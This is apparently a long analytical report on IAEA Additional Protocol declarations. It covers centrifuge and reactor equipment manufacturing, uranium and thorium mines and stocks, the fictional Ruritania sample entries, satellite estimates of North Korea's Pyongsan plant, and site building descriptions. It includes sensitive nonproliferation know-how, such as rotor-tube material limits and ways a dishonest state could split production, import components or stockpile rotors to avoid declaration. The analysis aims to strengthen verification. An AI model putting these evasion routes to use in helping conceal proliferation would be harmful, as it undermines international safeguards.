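| | Separation nozzles and vortex tubes | Swing gas round a tight bend, which throws heavier molecules outwards | A nozzle's channel typically has a radius of 0.1 mm or less |
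| | Uranium plasma generators | Turn uranium into a charged gas, from which a tuned electric field can pick out uranium-235 | The other equipment has nothing to work on without the plasma |
| Reactors | Zirconium tubes | Hold the fuel | Most power reactors use them, and the metal must contain very little hafnium, which absorbs neutrons |
| | Control rods | Absorb neutrons to slow or stop the chain reaction | Nearly every reactor needs them |
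| Heavy water and graphite | Heavy water and deuterium | Slow neutrons while absorbing very few | They allow a reactor to run on natural uranium |
| | Nuclear-grade graphite | Slows neutrons | It also allows the use of natural uranium, but ordinary graphite is too impure |
| Reprocessing and hot cells | Flasks for spent fuel | Shield and cool the fuel in transport or storage | Fuel has to get from the reactor to the reprocessing plant |
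| | Chopping machines | Cut spent fuel open so that acid can reach it | Radiation forces operators to work by remote control |
| | Criticality-safe tanks | Hold dissolved fuel in shapes too narrow for a chain reaction | An ordinary tank could cause a fatal accident |
| | Hot cells | Let staff handle very radioactive material from behind thick walls | Unshielded spent fuel can kill within minutes |

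The manufacturing list covers less equipment for plutonium than for enriched uranium. The usual reprocessing method dissolves the fuel in acid, then uses an oily liquid in a solvent extractor to draw out the plutonium. Solvent extractors are on the Annex II export list, but a state does not have to declare a firm that makes them for domestic use. This gap probably matters little, because a reprocessing plant also needs tanks before and after the extractor, and states must declare the makers of those tanks. Reactor pressure vessels and coolant pumps are also on the export list but not the manufacturing list.

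Several entries have numerical limits. Graphite counts as nuclear grade if it is purer than 5 parts per million boron equivalent and denser than 1.50 g/cm³. Boron equivalent is the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities in the graphite. The entry for heavy water covers any deuterium compound with more than one deuterium atom for every 5,000 hydrogen atoms. Ordinary water has about one in 6,400, so almost any enrichment counts.

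Neither of these entries has a minimum quantity. Read literally, the deuterium entry covers a laboratory supplier that makes a few grams of deuterated solvent, which is surely more detail than the Agency needs. A state reports exports only if they are for reactor use and exceed 200 kg of deuterium or 30 tonnes of graphite a year to one country. Zirconium tubes have a minimum because Annex II defines them as quantities above 500 kg in twelve months.

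A hot cell is declarable if it has a volume of at least 6 m³ (a cube about 1.8 metres on a side), shielding equivalent to at least half a metre of dense concrete, and equipment for remote operation. The volumes of interconnected cells are added together, so a builder cannot avoid the volume threshold by dividing one large cell into small connected ones, although several separate cells of 5 m³ would each fall below it.

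### Why rotor tubes are hard to make

A rotor tube is the spinning wall of a centrifuge. Annex II limits the tube's diameter and requires the wall to be no more than 12 millimetres thick. The wall moves at around 300 metres per second or more, close to the speed of sound in air.

The stress that this puts on a thin tube follows from a simple formula:

stress = density × (wall speed)²

A thicker wall does not help, because the extra metal adds load as fast as it adds strength. Ordinary structural steel has a density of about 7,850 kg/m³, so at 300 metres per second the stress is about 700 million newtons per square metre, and the steel would tear at roughly 400 to 550 million. The stress in an aluminium alloy, which is much lighter, would be only about 250 million. Annex II therefore specifies materials that are strong for their weight: aluminium alloys with a strength of at least 460 million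 newtons per square metre, maraging steel (a very strong nickel steel) with at least 2,050 million, and high-performance fibres such as carbon.

Besides finding the right material, the maker has to keep the tube very straight, round and even. A tube 150 millimetres in diameter has to turn more than 600 times a second to reach this speed, and a slight imbalance can destroy the machine. The maker has to repeat this precision for every machine in a plant, which may need thousands.

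A centrifuge needs many other parts. Caps close the ends of the tube, and a baffle inside it keeps the gas flows apart. Bellows, which are short flexible cylinders, join several tubes into a longer rotor. The rotor turns on a pivot at the bottom, and a magnetic bearing steadies it at the top. A frequency changer supplies the motor with current at 600 to 2,000 cycles per second, compared with 50 or 60 for mains electricity. Small tubes called scoops draw off the gas, and a housing keeps the rotor in a vacuum.

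All these parts are on the export list in Annex II, but making them domestically does not trigger a manufacturing declaration. Only making rotor tubes or assembling centrifuges does. A note in Annex II suggests that the stationary parts are exempt because they are "not difficult to fabricate" and need no unusual materials. This reason does not apply to end caps, baffles and bellows, which spin with the rotor tube and are made of the same special materials.

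### Splitting the work among workshops

Suppose a government spreads centrifuge production over six workshops. Five each make one component (tubes, bellows, end caps, bearings or motors), and the sixth assembles the centrifuges. The government must declare the tube maker and the assembler, and can leave out the other four. This is enough to count centrifuges, since every centrifuge needs at least one tube. If the declaration is honest, information about the motors would add little.

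Two workshops could also share the making of the tube, with one forming a cylinder with a wall thicker than 12 millimetres and the other thinning it. The first workshop is arguably making metal stock, and would then have nothing to declare. But at some point the cylinder meets the definition of a rotor tube, and the workshop where this happens is declarable. A government could dispute where that point lies, but it could hardly deny that there is one.

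Imported tubes are a bigger problem. If the exporting country has no Protocol, it need not report the shipment. The buyer could then add its own caps and bellows to make complete rotors. It is unclear whether this counts as "assembly of gas centrifuges", because Annex II treats a complete rotor as a component of a centrifuge. The buyer would certainly have to declare the place where it assembles whole centrifuges, but it might not assemble any until much later.

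The short list most helps a government that intends to lie. It has to conceal only the tube workshop and the assembly hall, while the makers of bellows, caps and motors can work openly without being declared. If those firms were declarable too, the government would also have to hide them or explain whom they supply, and each false statement would give inspectors another chance to find a contradiction.

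The end cap is probably the best candidate for a second trigger. Every rotor needs end caps, whereas a rotor with a single tube does not need bellows. The definition would cover only caps "especially designed or prepared" for centrifuges, so few innocent firms would have to report. The burden on firms also seems light. The American *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* (2011) includes an official estimate that about 129 respondents would together spend 844 hours a year on the Protocol's reporting requirements, or about six and a half hours each.

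Still, a government that leaves one workshop out of its declaration can also leave out another. Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues, in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards*, favour updating both annexes but expect better checking to expose more secret work than longer declarations would. They suggest giving inspectors checklists and background documents on each Annex I activity. Their view seems right for centrifuges. Adding end caps would be a modest improvement, useful mainly if the Agency had other information to compare with the extra entries.

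### What goes into an entry

The usual format comes from the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). States do not have to follow it, but nearly all states that had submitted declarations before 2004 did. Each entry covers one activity at one location. A firm that makes rotor tubes in two towns needs two entries, and so does a firm that makes control rods and graphite at the same address.

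An entry gives the number of the Annex I activity, the name of the organisation and the exact address where the work takes place. The address of a parent company's headquarters is not enough, because the Agency must be able to find the place on a map, see how close it is to other declared places, and identify it unambiguously if it asks for a visit. If the address does not make the location clear, the state adds geographic coordinates.

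If the workshop is on a nuclear site, the state also gives the site's code and a reference to the entry for the building. The reference "3-21", for example, means entry 21 of the state's third declaration. An analyst can then compare the state's declaration of the building with its declaration of the work inside.

The remaining column is for the scale of operations. The state briefly describes the activity and its products so that the IAEA can see how they relate to the country's nuclear programme and its exports. It then gives either the approximate capacity and how much of it the workshop used, or just the amount produced. The state may also note that it will want managed access, a visit arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing industrial secrets. The IAEA would like to have this notice before it asks to visit.

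The IAEA's 2016 guidance slightly changed the measure for a state's initial declaration. The state can give either total production over the previous twelve months, or the workshop's capacity and how much of it the workshop "typically" uses. The fixed twelve months is an improvement because the 2004 text refers to production during the declaration period, and an initial declaration often has only a single date. The word "typically" makes the second option less useful because a state could average out an unusually busy year.

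The American form for manufacturing on nuclear sites has a space for approximate annual production but none for capacity, although the United States had defended having manufacturers report both during the negotiations. Firms give exact figures below ten, round to the nearest ten up to 1,000, and use two significant figures above that. The American form for uranium concentration plants has spaces for both capacity and production.

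### Ruritania's entries

The IAEA illustrates the format with sample declarations from an imaginary country called Ruritania. The first four rows below come from its initial declaration, dated October 2001, and the last two from an update in May 2002.

| Product | Capacity or size | Use of capacity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes and centrifuges | About 200 a year | 20 made | Pilot enrichment plant |
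| Heavy water | About 200 tonnes a year | About 50% | Nearly all nuclear |
| Nuclear-grade graphite | About 1,000 tonnes a year | About 60% | About 10 tonnes nuclear |
| Beryllium and bismuth (voluntary entry) | Not given | Several kg and several tens of kg | Not given |
| Heavy water, updated | About 300 tonnes a year | About 70% | Nearly all nuclear, at home or in a stock for export |
| Hot cells | Ten connected cells, about 32 m³ in all | Under construction | Radioisotopes for medicine and industry |

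The centrifuge maker, Rotating Machines Inc., could make about 200 machines a year and made 20. An analyst would want to know why it has ten times the capacity it uses. The reason could be innocent, for example if the government has postponed a larger enrichment plant. But if the firm secretly ran at full capacity, it would produce about 180 undeclared centrifuges a year, or 900 in five years. The declaration cannot show which is true, but it gives the Agency an address and a specific question to ask there.

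Janssens and colleagues call finding such "extra-production" a major challenge in a country that already makes the equipment legitimately. They suggest looking at purchases of special materials that only a few producers in the world supply. They also suggest checking whether the known machines could have made the extra items or whether the country has bought more machines. If Ruritania had declared only its production of 20 centrifuges, as the American form would allow, an analyst would have had no reason to investigate.

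In May 2002 Ruritania reports that another organisation, the Advanced Project Agency, has expanded and now leases half of the building where the firm works. Ruritania sends no new entry for the centrifuges, so under the guidelines the IAEA assumes that the old one is still valid. An analyst who follows the cross-reference from the centrifuge entry to the building might reasonably ask whether the firm can still make 200 centrifuges a year in the remaining space, and what the tenant is doing in the other half.

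Specialty Metals Co., the graphite maker, produces about 600 tonnes a year and sells all but about 10 tonnes to non-nuclear buyers. Declaring the firm makes sense even though 98% of its business is unrelated to nuclear energy, because the graphite is equally suitable for a reactor whoever buys it. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, contained only between 300 and 400 tonnes. If the firm sells the other 590 tonnes abroad for non-nuclear purposes, the state does not have to report the exports, and the government decides whether a purpose is nuclear. The manufacturing entry may then be the only place in any declaration where this graphite appears.

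Ruritania's heavy water output rises from about 100 tonnes a year to about 210. Part of the output goes into a stock for export, which Ruritania does not have to report until it is shipped. Since some research reactors need only tens of tonnes, the Agency would have good reason to ask how large the stock is.

The ten hot cells average about 3.2 m³, so a typical one would fall below the limit if it stood alone, but they are declarable because they are connected. The IAEA's example seems to contain a mistake. Construction began in July 2001, so under the Agency's own rules the cells should already have been in the October declaration. An analyst who found this discrepancy in a real declaration would have to ask about it, and the explanation would probably be that a ministry had overlooked a form.

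### What a state may leave out

A state does not have to declare firms that make parts for hot cells, such as shielded windows and the mechanical arms that staff operate from outside. This exclusion does little harm, because hospital suppliers and ordinary laboratories use similar parts, so a declaration would rarely point to reprocessing. The Agency does lose some early warning. A government building a secret cell may order windows and arms before construction starts, and it can buy both from a domestic firm that has nothing to declare.

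A state does not have to declare manufacturing it commissions abroad either, on the grounds that the other country's export declarations will generally cover the products. It must, however, declare the fuel cycle research it funds anywhere in the world. The manufacturing exclusion works well if the other country has a full Protocol, but if it has none, neither government has to declare the work. Even with a full Protocol, the products are declared as exports only after they leave the country, and only if they are on Annex II, which does not include flasks for spent fuel. The loss of information could be serious for rotor tubes made in a country outside the Protocol, but is minor for most other arrangements.

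When a workshop stops making a listed item, or a builder finishes a hot cell, the state sends a final notice. It need not mention the place again unless the work restarts, which it must declare in its next annual update. The Agency still has the address, but it no longer learns whether the owner has scrapped the machines, sold them or kept them ready for use.

The exclusion of unused capability matters more. A firm with suitable machines, drawings and experienced staff has nothing to declare until it starts production, yet capability is part of what the Agency tries to assess. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to weapons-usable material, and group the routes by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or five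 years or more. The estimates take into account the industrial infrastructure and essential equipment that a secret plant would require. Idle rotor-making machines could shorten such an estimate considerably, but the Agency would have to learn about them from a source other than the declaration.

The exclusion is reasonable because nobody could draw up a complete list of firms that might be able to make a rotor tube. A workable, narrower duty would require a firm that has made a listed item to keep reporting its capacity until it dismantles or sells the equipment. This would cover the most capable firms without drawing in the rest of the engineering industry.

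A manufacturing entry also gives the rate of production but not the number of finished rotors the country already has. The Agency can add up the annual figures once the Protocol is in force, but it has no starting balance, because the first declaration covers at most about a year of earlier production. A government could make 5,000 rotors, close the workshop, and bring a Protocol into force two years later. If it kept the rotors in a warehouse away from any nuclear site, it would not have to include them in any declaration.

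## Declaring uranium mines and concentration plants, and checking the figures

A state has to declare its uranium mines and concentration plants, and any large stocks of uranium ore concentrate, although it may keep finished rotor tubes in a warehouse without declaring them. Article 2.a.(v) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) covers the mines and plants, and Article 2.a.(vi) covers the concentrate in storage and in trade. Both articles cover uranium that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards.

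### What the state reports

A state declares the location, status and estimated capacity of each mine and concentration plant, but gives actual output only as a national total unless the IAEA asks about a single mine or plant. The Protocol sets no deadline for answering such a request, so the IAEA's guidelines suggest 60 days, the same as the Protocol's deadline for confirming an equipment import.

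There is no minimum size, so even a plant that makes one tonne a year needs an entry. A mine and plant at the same place can share an entry. As with workshops, the location must be exact, which for a remote mine usually means coordinates. Capacity and output are declared in tonnes of uranium rather than tonnes of concentrate. A state that gave tonnes of concentrate by mistake would overstate its output by about 18%, because the oxide U3O8, the usual form of concentrate, is 85% uranium by weight.

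The guidelines distinguish operating, temporarily closed and permanently closed mines. A temporarily closed mine keeps its declared capacity, because the Agency wants to know how much uranium a country could produce as well as how much it does. A permanently closed mine needs to be declared only once, with a capacity of zero. A government could abuse this by calling a mine permanently closed while keeping the shafts pumped dry. The United States sensibly tests whether the mine and its infrastructure could still operate. Even an entry of zero is useful, because analysts can use the mine's coordinates to look for new digging.

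States must also declare places where uranium is, or has been, a by-product. Phosphate rock, the raw material of most phosphate fertiliser, often contains around a hundred grams of uranium per tonne, and a fertiliser plant can extract it from phosphoric acid. Iraq obtained roughly 100 tonnes of uranium this way during the 1980s, at a plant in Al Qaim. States need not declare a fertiliser plant that has always left the uranium in its product, however much it could recover. This rule is probably right, because otherwise states would have to declare much of the world's fertiliser industry. But a government could add a recovery unit to an existing plant, and the change might be hard to notice from outside.

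States must declare thorium concentration plants but not thorium mines. The draft of May 1996, which Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce, would have required them to declare the mines too. This probably changed because hardly anyone digs a mine for thorium. Most of it is in monazite, a mineral that companies extract from beach sands along with titanium ores, or process for its rare earths. If states had to declare thorium mines, the rule could have covered sand quarries whose owners had no interest in thorium, whereas a concentration plant is built to separate thorium on purpose.

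### Estimates instead of accounts

Governments had long resisted extending safeguards to mines. In 1996 IAEA staff reassured them that the types of information the agency wanted were "no different" from those they already gave to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The two agencies use that data for the Red Book, a survey of uranium resources, production and demand published every two years.

The comparison made the proposal sound a little more modest than it was. States contribute to the Red Book voluntarily, whereas a state that gives a false figure under the Protocol breaks a binding agreement, and inspectors may visit the mine. But the staff were right that few states would have to collect new information.

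The 1996 draft would also have required states to declare the actual output of each mine. Under the final text, they provide this only when the IAEA requests it, presumably for the same commercial reasons that negotiators removed production figures for workshops. States must still declare each mine's capacity, which they can avoid doing for workshops. Uranium companies often publish the capacity of their mines, so declaring it was less likely to harm them commercially.

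The Protocol does not require detailed material accounting for mines, and it would be hard to do. An operator would have to measure what enters a plant, what leaves and what remains inside, and explain any difference. A concentration plant can measure its product well, because buyers pay for the uranium in each drum. But the operator knows how much uranium is in the ore only from samples, and the concentration varies through the rock.

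If a plant recovers 80% of the uranium in its ore and produces 250 tonnes of uranium a year, the ore must contain about 312 tonnes. If the estimate of the average ore grade, the share of uranium in the ore, is wrong by 5%, the calculated input will be off by nearly 16 tonnes. Inspectors comparing input with output would find gaps of this size every year even if nobody had stolen any uranium.

The Agency could still monitor the output closely, as it did for some years with Iran's concentrate. Monitoring every mine this way would be expensive, and concentrate needs much more processing before it can be used in a weapon. Rough figures therefore seem a reasonable compromise for most countries.

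### Ruritania's mines

The IAEA's imaginary country of Ruritania declares six uranium operations and one for thorium as of October 2001. The table groups them by operator.

| Operator | Operation | Status | Capacity or output (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comstock | Uranium mine and concentration plant | Operating | 300 |
| Comstock | Uranium mine and concentration plant | Permanently closed | 0 |
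| Eldorado | Uranium mine | Operating | 90 |
| Eldorado | Uranium mine | Temporarily closed | 40 |
| Eldorado | Uranium concentration plant | Operating | 90 |
| Rurifert | By-product uranium at a phosphate plant | Operating | 1 |
| J. Roger Milling | Thorium concentration plant | Operating | 100 |
| Ruritania | All uranium | Actual output | 250 |
| Ruritania | All thorium | Actual output | 90 |

Adding up all the uranium capacities gives 521 tonnes, but this counts Eldorado's uranium once at the mine and again at the plant. Since ore becomes concentrate only at a plant, the useful figure is the capacity of the plants:

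300 + 90 + 1 = 391 tonnes

Ruritania produced 250 tonnes, or 64% of its capacity, leaving 141 tonnes unused. An analyst should ask why, although the reason is often innocent. The shortfall is unremarkable compared with the fall in Canada's production. *Uranium Production by Country*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, shows that Canada's production fell from 14,039 tonnes in 2016 to 3,885 in 2020 and recovered to 14,309 in 2024. It fell because Canadian companies closed mines, first because of low prices and then because of the pandemic.

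The national total also gives little information about each plant. If Eldorado and Rurifert ran at full capacity, Comstock made 159 tonnes, or 53% of its capacity. If they made nothing, Comstock made all 250 tonnes, or 83% of its capacity. The right to request individual figures is valuable because Comstock's output alone would remove most of this uncertainty, and inspectors could compare it with the company's records.

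Eldorado's two mines could together supply 130 tonnes a year, and the declaration links both to a plant that can handle only 90. The figures fit while the smaller mine stays closed, and it may have closed because the plant lacked capacity. But if satellite images showed digging at the smaller mine while the other was running normally, the Agency would have to ask where the extra ore was going.

Other oddities look like clerical errors, and real declarations surely contain similar ones. Comstock's closed mine has the same address as its working one, but the coordinates put it about 80 kilometres away, probably because someone typed 18 degrees of longitude instead of 17. Two entries are numbered 7, so a later cross-reference to "6-7" could mean either the phosphate plant or the national total. An analyst has to sort out such mistakes before treating any difference as suspicious.

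In the May 2002 update, the thorium plant has closed for at least two years for maintenance and new construction, and its declared capacity has fallen from 100 tonnes to zero, but Eldorado's temporarily closed mine kept its capacity of 40. Zero may be accurate if the builders have dismantled the old thorium plant. If they have not, the figure leaves out capacity that could be restarted. In either case, the Agency should ask how much the rebuilt plant will be able to produce.

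### Where full safeguards begin

Under paragraph 34(c), full accounting begins when uranium of a "composition and purity" suitable for fuel or enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when the state imports it. This is called the starting point of safeguards.

Before that point, paragraphs 34(a) and 34(b) require reports only on certain trade. The Protocol leaves that point unchanged, but also requires information about mines and stocks, and about trade for non-nuclear uses such as pigments and ceramics.

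| Material | Duty under the basic agreement | What the Protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in a mine or concentration plant | None | The entries under Article 2.a.(v) |
| Concentrate in stock at home | None | Stocks above a threshold |
| Exports to a state without nuclear weapons, for nuclear use | Quantity, composition and destination | Nothing |
| Exports to a nuclear-weapon state, for nuclear use | None | Nothing |
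| Imports for nuclear use | Quantity and composition | Nothing |
| Exports and imports for non-nuclear use | None | Trade above a threshold |
| Uranium pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Full accounting | Not applicable |

The gap in the fourth row is surprising, because several of the world's large conversion plants are in nuclear-weapon states. A mining country can sell thousands of tonnes to them without having to report the sales under either agreement, though many governments report them voluntarily. The gap matters less than it might because the buyer already has nuclear weapons, but it makes it harder to work out how much of a country's output stayed in the country.

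A state must declare its stocks at each location with more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. It must also add up its stocks at other locations with more than one tonne each, and declare the total if it exceeds the same 10- or 20-tonne limit. The negotiators took these limits from the basic agreement, which lets a state exempt up to the same amounts from safeguards.

The same limits apply to non-nuclear trade. A state adds small exports together only if they go to the same country, but it adds small imports together whatever their origin. Ruritania sent three shipments of 4.2, 3.2 and 4.9 tonnes of uranium to Smalitania, another country invented by the IAEA. The total was 12.3 tonnes, so Ruritania had to declare all three. If the last shipment had gone to a different country, it would not have had to declare any of them.

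A state need not declare uranium once it is in its final non-nuclear form, such as a ceramic glaze. This spares the Agency from tracking products such as glazed dishes, and recovering the uranium from them for a weapons programme would be laborious.

Later IAEA policy brought full safeguards closer to the mine. In 2003 the Agency moved the practical starting point from the end of conversion to an earlier stage in the conversion plant, when the purified uranium is still in solution. About ten years later it clarified that full safeguards also apply to concentrate that is already pure enough for fuel, even if it comes from a concentration plant. The starting point therefore depends on the purity of the product rather than the name of the plant.

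This follows the wording of paragraph 34(c) better than the old practice did, and modern plants can make very pure concentrate. But it also gives operators an incentive to avoid full accounting by leaving slightly more impurity in the product, which a conversion plant would remove anyway.

### Following Ruritania's concentrate

Ruritania declares 1,634 tonnes of uranium in stock in October 2001. About 1,000 tonnes of this is a national stockpile with no decided use. The stockpile equals four years of national output, so the Agency would naturally ask what the government plans to do with it. A conversion company has another 184 tonnes, and the rest is for paint and ceramics.

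By the end of December, the stocks have fallen by 5 tonnes, to 1,629. In the same three months Ruritania declares 12.1 tonnes of imports and 28.3 tonnes of exports, all for non-nuclear use. If its mines kept producing at 250 tonnes a year, they added about 62 tonnes. The amount that left the stocks in some other way is then:

62 + 12 − 28 + 5 = 51 tonnes

These 51 tonnes are not necessarily missing. The conversion company may have purified some, which would then appear in the ordinary nuclear accounts. Ruritania may have sold some abroad as reactor fuel, and paint and ceramics makers may have used the rest. The Agency can trace the purified uranium and at least part of the exports through other reports, but it has no figure for what went into finished paint and ceramics. If a factory claimed to have turned 20 tonnes of uranium into glaze, inspectors would need to see its sales records or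 its stock to test the claim.

### Checking against published figures

The Red Book is an obvious first source to compare with the declaration. If a ministry reports production of 400 tonnes to the OECD and 250 tonnes to the IAEA, one of the figures is wrong or the two cover different things. But both figures come from the same government, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are correct, and the comparison is better at finding mistakes than lies.

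Company reports are more independent, especially if a company has outside shareholders and auditors, but companies count production differently. World Nuclear News' *Mid-year updates from major uranium producers* (2026) gives two examples. Cameco, a Canadian producer, reported 10.1 million pounds of U3O8 (about 3,900 tonnes of uranium) from its Canadian operations in the first half of 2026, counting only its share of the mines it owns with partners. Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state producer, forecast 27,500 to 29,000 tonnes for the year, counting the full output of its mines, including its partners' shares. An analyst who missed this difference could easily report a false discrepancy.

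Such reports can also explain a real fall in output. In May 2026 a bridge on the main supply route to two of Cameco's sites collapsed because of a flood. Production at the Key Lake plant stopped for a time, and mining at McArthur River slowed for about two weeks. An analyst who knew this would not need to ask Canada why the plant had been idle.

Published figures are much less useful for secretive countries. The World Nuclear Association has only estimates for China, and it lists the same figure, 1,885 tonnes, for 2018, 2019 and 2020. Real output hardly ever stays the same to the tonne for three years, so someone most likely carried forward an old number. Comparing a declaration with it would reveal almost nothing.

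### What satellites can see

Satellite images are more useful when a government cannot be trusted, because the government does not control them. Hanham, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Monitoring Uranium Mining and Milling in China and North Korea* that open pits are the easiest type of mine to spot. The entrances to underground mines can be very hard to find, although conveyor belts and heaps of waste rock may reveal them.

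In situ mines are the hardest to see. Their operators pump a liquid through wells to dissolve the uranium underground and bring it to the surface. These mines have wells, pipes and a fairly small plant, but no pit or heap of crushed ore. They now produce over 55% of the world's uranium, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Uranium Mining Production*. Searching only for pits and waste heaps would therefore miss most of today's production.

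Analysts also cannot tell what a mine produces just by seeing it. Uranium and copper mines use much of the same equipment, and *Identification of Uranium Mill Sites From Open Source Satellite Images* (2022), from the Indian research institute NIAS, reports that the literature describes no visual or spectral sign unique to uranium mines. A declaration solves this problem for the mines it includes, so analysts can concentrate on whether each mine's activity matches its declared status and capacity.

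Concentration plants are easier to recognise. After acid has dissolved the uranium, many plants separate the liquid from the leftover rock, called tailings, in a row of large round settling tanks. The tailings go into a pond, usually nearby. Researchers have tried to estimate output from both the tanks and the tailings.

### How much uranium does Pyongsan produce?

North Korea told the IAEA about two uranium mines and two concentration plants in 1992, although it had no Additional Protocol. The plant at Pakchon has long been inactive. The plant at Pyongsan is the only confirmed source of the country's uranium concentrate, and two groups of researchers have estimated its output from images.

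Hanham and colleagues used a formula from researchers in India:

output = k × (ore grade)^a × (number of tanks)^b × (tank area)^c

Here k, a, b and c are constants. The group first tried the formula on China's Fuzhou plant. It gave 249 tonnes a year, 29% less than the 350 tonnes China reports, which the group considered reasonably close. But no tanks were visible at Fuzhou, so the group had assumed that it had four of average size. A different number could have made the result much better or much worse, so the test provides little evidence about the formula's accuracy.

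At Pyongsan they again could not see the tanks they wanted to count, so they assumed that the buildings contained two to four tanks, each 25 metres across. They had two sources for the ore grade, a 1979 Hungarian diplomatic telegram that suggested 0.26% uranium and a defector who said about 0.8%.

Park, McNulty and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Uranium Ore Processing Activities Using Satellite Imagery at Pyongsan*, went through the plant building by building. They identified a settling tank 17 metres wide, which would suit a plant that handled between 370 and 1,500 tonnes of ore a day. From the size of the plant and the rest of its equipment, they put the capacity at 750 to 1,200 tonnes a day. Geological studies suggested that the ore contained only 0.01 to 0.03% uranium. The group used the upper figure and assumed that the plant recovered 80% of the uranium and ran for 300 days a year.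 At the higher capacity, this gives:

1,200 tonnes × 300 days × 0.0003 × 0.8 = about 86 tonnes of uranium

They then checked this against the tailings. Since more than 99% of the ore ends up as waste, the size of the tailings pond shows roughly how much ore the plant has processed. By mid-2020 the pond covered about 138,000 square metres behind a dam three to five metres high. Allowing for the valley's sloping sides, the group estimated that it held about 250,000 cubic metres, with less than 300,000 tonnes of solid waste. That averages about 16,500 tonnes of ore a year since the first available satellite image, or around a twentieth of the plant's capacity. With the same ore grade and recovery, the plant would have produced only about 4 tonnes of uranium a year.

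| Basis of the estimate | Ore grade | Uranium (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Hanham and colleagues, four tanks | 0.8% | 886 |
| Hanham and colleagues, two tanks | 0.8% | 456 |
| Hanham and colleagues, four tanks | 0.26% | 529 |
| Hanham and colleagues, two tanks | 0.26% | 273 |
| Park and colleagues, plant at full capacity | 0.03% | 50 to 90 |
| Ore rate from the tailings | 0.03% | About 4 |

The highest estimate is more than 200 times the lowest. Much of the difference comes from the ore grade, which nobody can see from space. In Hanham and colleagues' results, lowering the grade from 0.8% to 0.26% reduces the estimated output by 40%. If this relationship holds down to 0.03%, their formula gives roughly 100 to 200 tonnes, not far above the other group's figure for a plant at full capacity.

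The figure of 4 tonnes a year is also hard to believe because North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor needs about 60 tonnes of uranium in concentrate for each load of fuel, which lasts two to three years if the reactor runs continuously. Four tonnes a year would add up to at most 12 tonnes in that time. With the Hungarian grade of 0.26%, the same amount of ore would yield about 34 tonnes a year, which would be enough. Either the ore is richer than Park and colleagues assumed, the tailings are deeper than they look, some of the waste has gone elsewhere, or the reactor has been using older stocks. Park and colleagues call their volume estimate speculative.

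Their finding that the plant has spare capacity is more convincing, because a large error in the volume would not change it. They also conclude that North Korea has no need for a second plant of similar size. This is useful to anyone looking for hidden sites, though it does not rule out a smaller plant or a backup for Pyongsan.

Images are better at showing change. 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, reports in *Pyongsan Uranium Mines* (2023) that a large new heap of waste rock had appeared at one mine by May 2022, which is clear evidence of mining. It found little visible evidence of whether the concentration plant was running. In images from April 2026, Daily NK (2026) found new construction, freight traffic and growing waste deposits at the plant. These findings are good evidence that Pyongsan is active, but they would hardly help an inspector decide whether a declared output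 of 50 tonnes should have been 80.

### What a visit could add

Inspectors visiting Pyongsan could probably determine the ore grade in a day. Under the Protocol, inspectors at a declared mine or concentration plant may take samples and measurements, count drums, and examine records of where the material came from and where it went. The IAEA may visit such places selectively, without first finding an inconsistency. The state cannot offer to answer the question by means other than a visit, as it can for a workshop. The IAEA therefore has strong access rights at mines, even though the figures in the declaration are vague.

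Samples can also show whether concentrate came from the mine that a state says it did. Different deposits contain different mixtures of rare earths and other impurities, and some of this pattern survives processing. If a laboratory found that a concentrate's pattern matched none of a country's declared mines, the Agency would have good reason to suspect an undeclared mine or an unreported import. The method works best with reference samples from the declared mines, so the Agency should collect them before a dispute arises. It is less useful for very pure concentrate, because purification removes much of the impurity pattern.

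### Where the world's uranium comes from

The world produced about 60,000 tonnes of uranium in 2024, judging by the World Nuclear Association's national figures and shares. The seven largest producing countries in its data all have Protocols in force, though Russia's and China's are limited.

| Country | Output in 2024 (tonnes of uranium) | Approximate share | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 23,270 | 39% | Full |
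| Canada | 14,309 | 24% | Full |
| Namibia | 7,333 | 12% | Full |
| Australia | 4,598 | 8% | Full |
| Uzbekistan | 4,000 (estimate) | 7% | Full |
| Russia | 2,738 | 5% | Limited |
| China | 1,600 (estimate) | 3% | Limited |

The five countries with full Protocols produced about 89% of the world's uranium, or about 96% with Russia and China included. The pattern has not changed much since. The trade publication Mining Technology estimates that world output grew by 6.1% in 2025 and that Kazakhstan's share stayed at 39%. American output quadrupled, from 326 tonnes to 1,316, partly because a mine in Arizona increased production. The American Protocol covers civilian mines, so this growth should appear in the country's declarations.

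High coverage of world output offers limited reassurance, because the large producers sell mostly to foreign power companies, while a weapons programme can manage with a small mine. Pyongsan would produce only about 0.15% of the world's uranium even at the 90 tonnes a year that Park and colleagues consider its maximum. Brazil, Iran and Pakistan also mine uranium without a Protocol in force, and India's Protocol does not require it to declare its mines.

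## Describing every building on a nuclear site

Article 2.a.(iii) of the Protocol requires the state to send the IAEA a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building on it, including non-nuclear ones such as the cafeteria. Each description must give the building's use and, if they aren't obvious from the use, its contents.

The Protocol requires a description of every building on a nuclear site because such a site is a convenient place for secret work. A government that wants to separate a little plutonium needs staff who can handle radioactive material, shielded rooms, filtered ventilation, a way to dispose of the waste, and guards who don't attract attention. A declared research centre already has all of this. In its 2004 guidelines, the IAEA says the article is meant to provide assurance that no undeclared activity is using the "manpower, technology, equipment and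 services" of the declared programme, as Iraq's undeclared work did at Tuwaitha. Sampling is also somewhat less conclusive at a nuclear site. Traces of plutonium would be hard to explain in a car factory, but they might have an innocent source at a centre with hot cells.

Inspectors visit these sites regularly, so a careful government might build its secret laboratory elsewhere. It would then have to pay for a second set of services and hide those too, and new construction in a remote area can attract attention. The declaration is therefore worth having even if it only drives secret work away from nuclear sites, although the Agency then has a much larger area to search.

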